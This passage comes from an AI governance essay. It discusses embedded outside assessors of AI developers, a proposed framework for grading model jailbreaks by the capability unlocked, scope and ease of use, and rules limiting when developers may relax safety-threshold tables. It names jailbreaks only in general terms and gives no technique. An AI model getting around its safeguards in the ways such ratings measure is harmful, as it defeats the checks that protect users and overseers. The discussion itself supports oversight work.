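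Outside assessors can make the measurements more credible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their independence depends partly on who controls publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any of it, though it did neither.

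Developers also need a common way to describe how serious a failure is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the criteria as the capability a jailbreak unlocks, its scope and its ease of use. Such a rating could help a developer decide whether a failed filter needs a routine repair or an immediate return to a lower exposure band.

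### Who may change the table

Safety engineers may object to any fixed table. Feakins and colleagues argue that turning safety arguments into hard standards loses the flexibility that makes safety cases useful. A table can also encourage a developer to aim only for the minimum in each cell and overlook a danger that none of the domains covers. But a table gives outsiders a default they can check, and a safety case can justify stricter measures or support an expert review. The scheme would be weaker if it replaced the safety case altogether.

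Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that there will be too much flexibility. He expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it but seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need relaxing, but wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a particular model.

One rule would address part of this concern. Developers could tighten the table at any time, but they could relax it only with an outside body's approval, and only for models whose training began after that approval. This would prevent a company from moving a boundary because its newest model had just crossed it, though it would sometimes delay a model that turns out to be safe.
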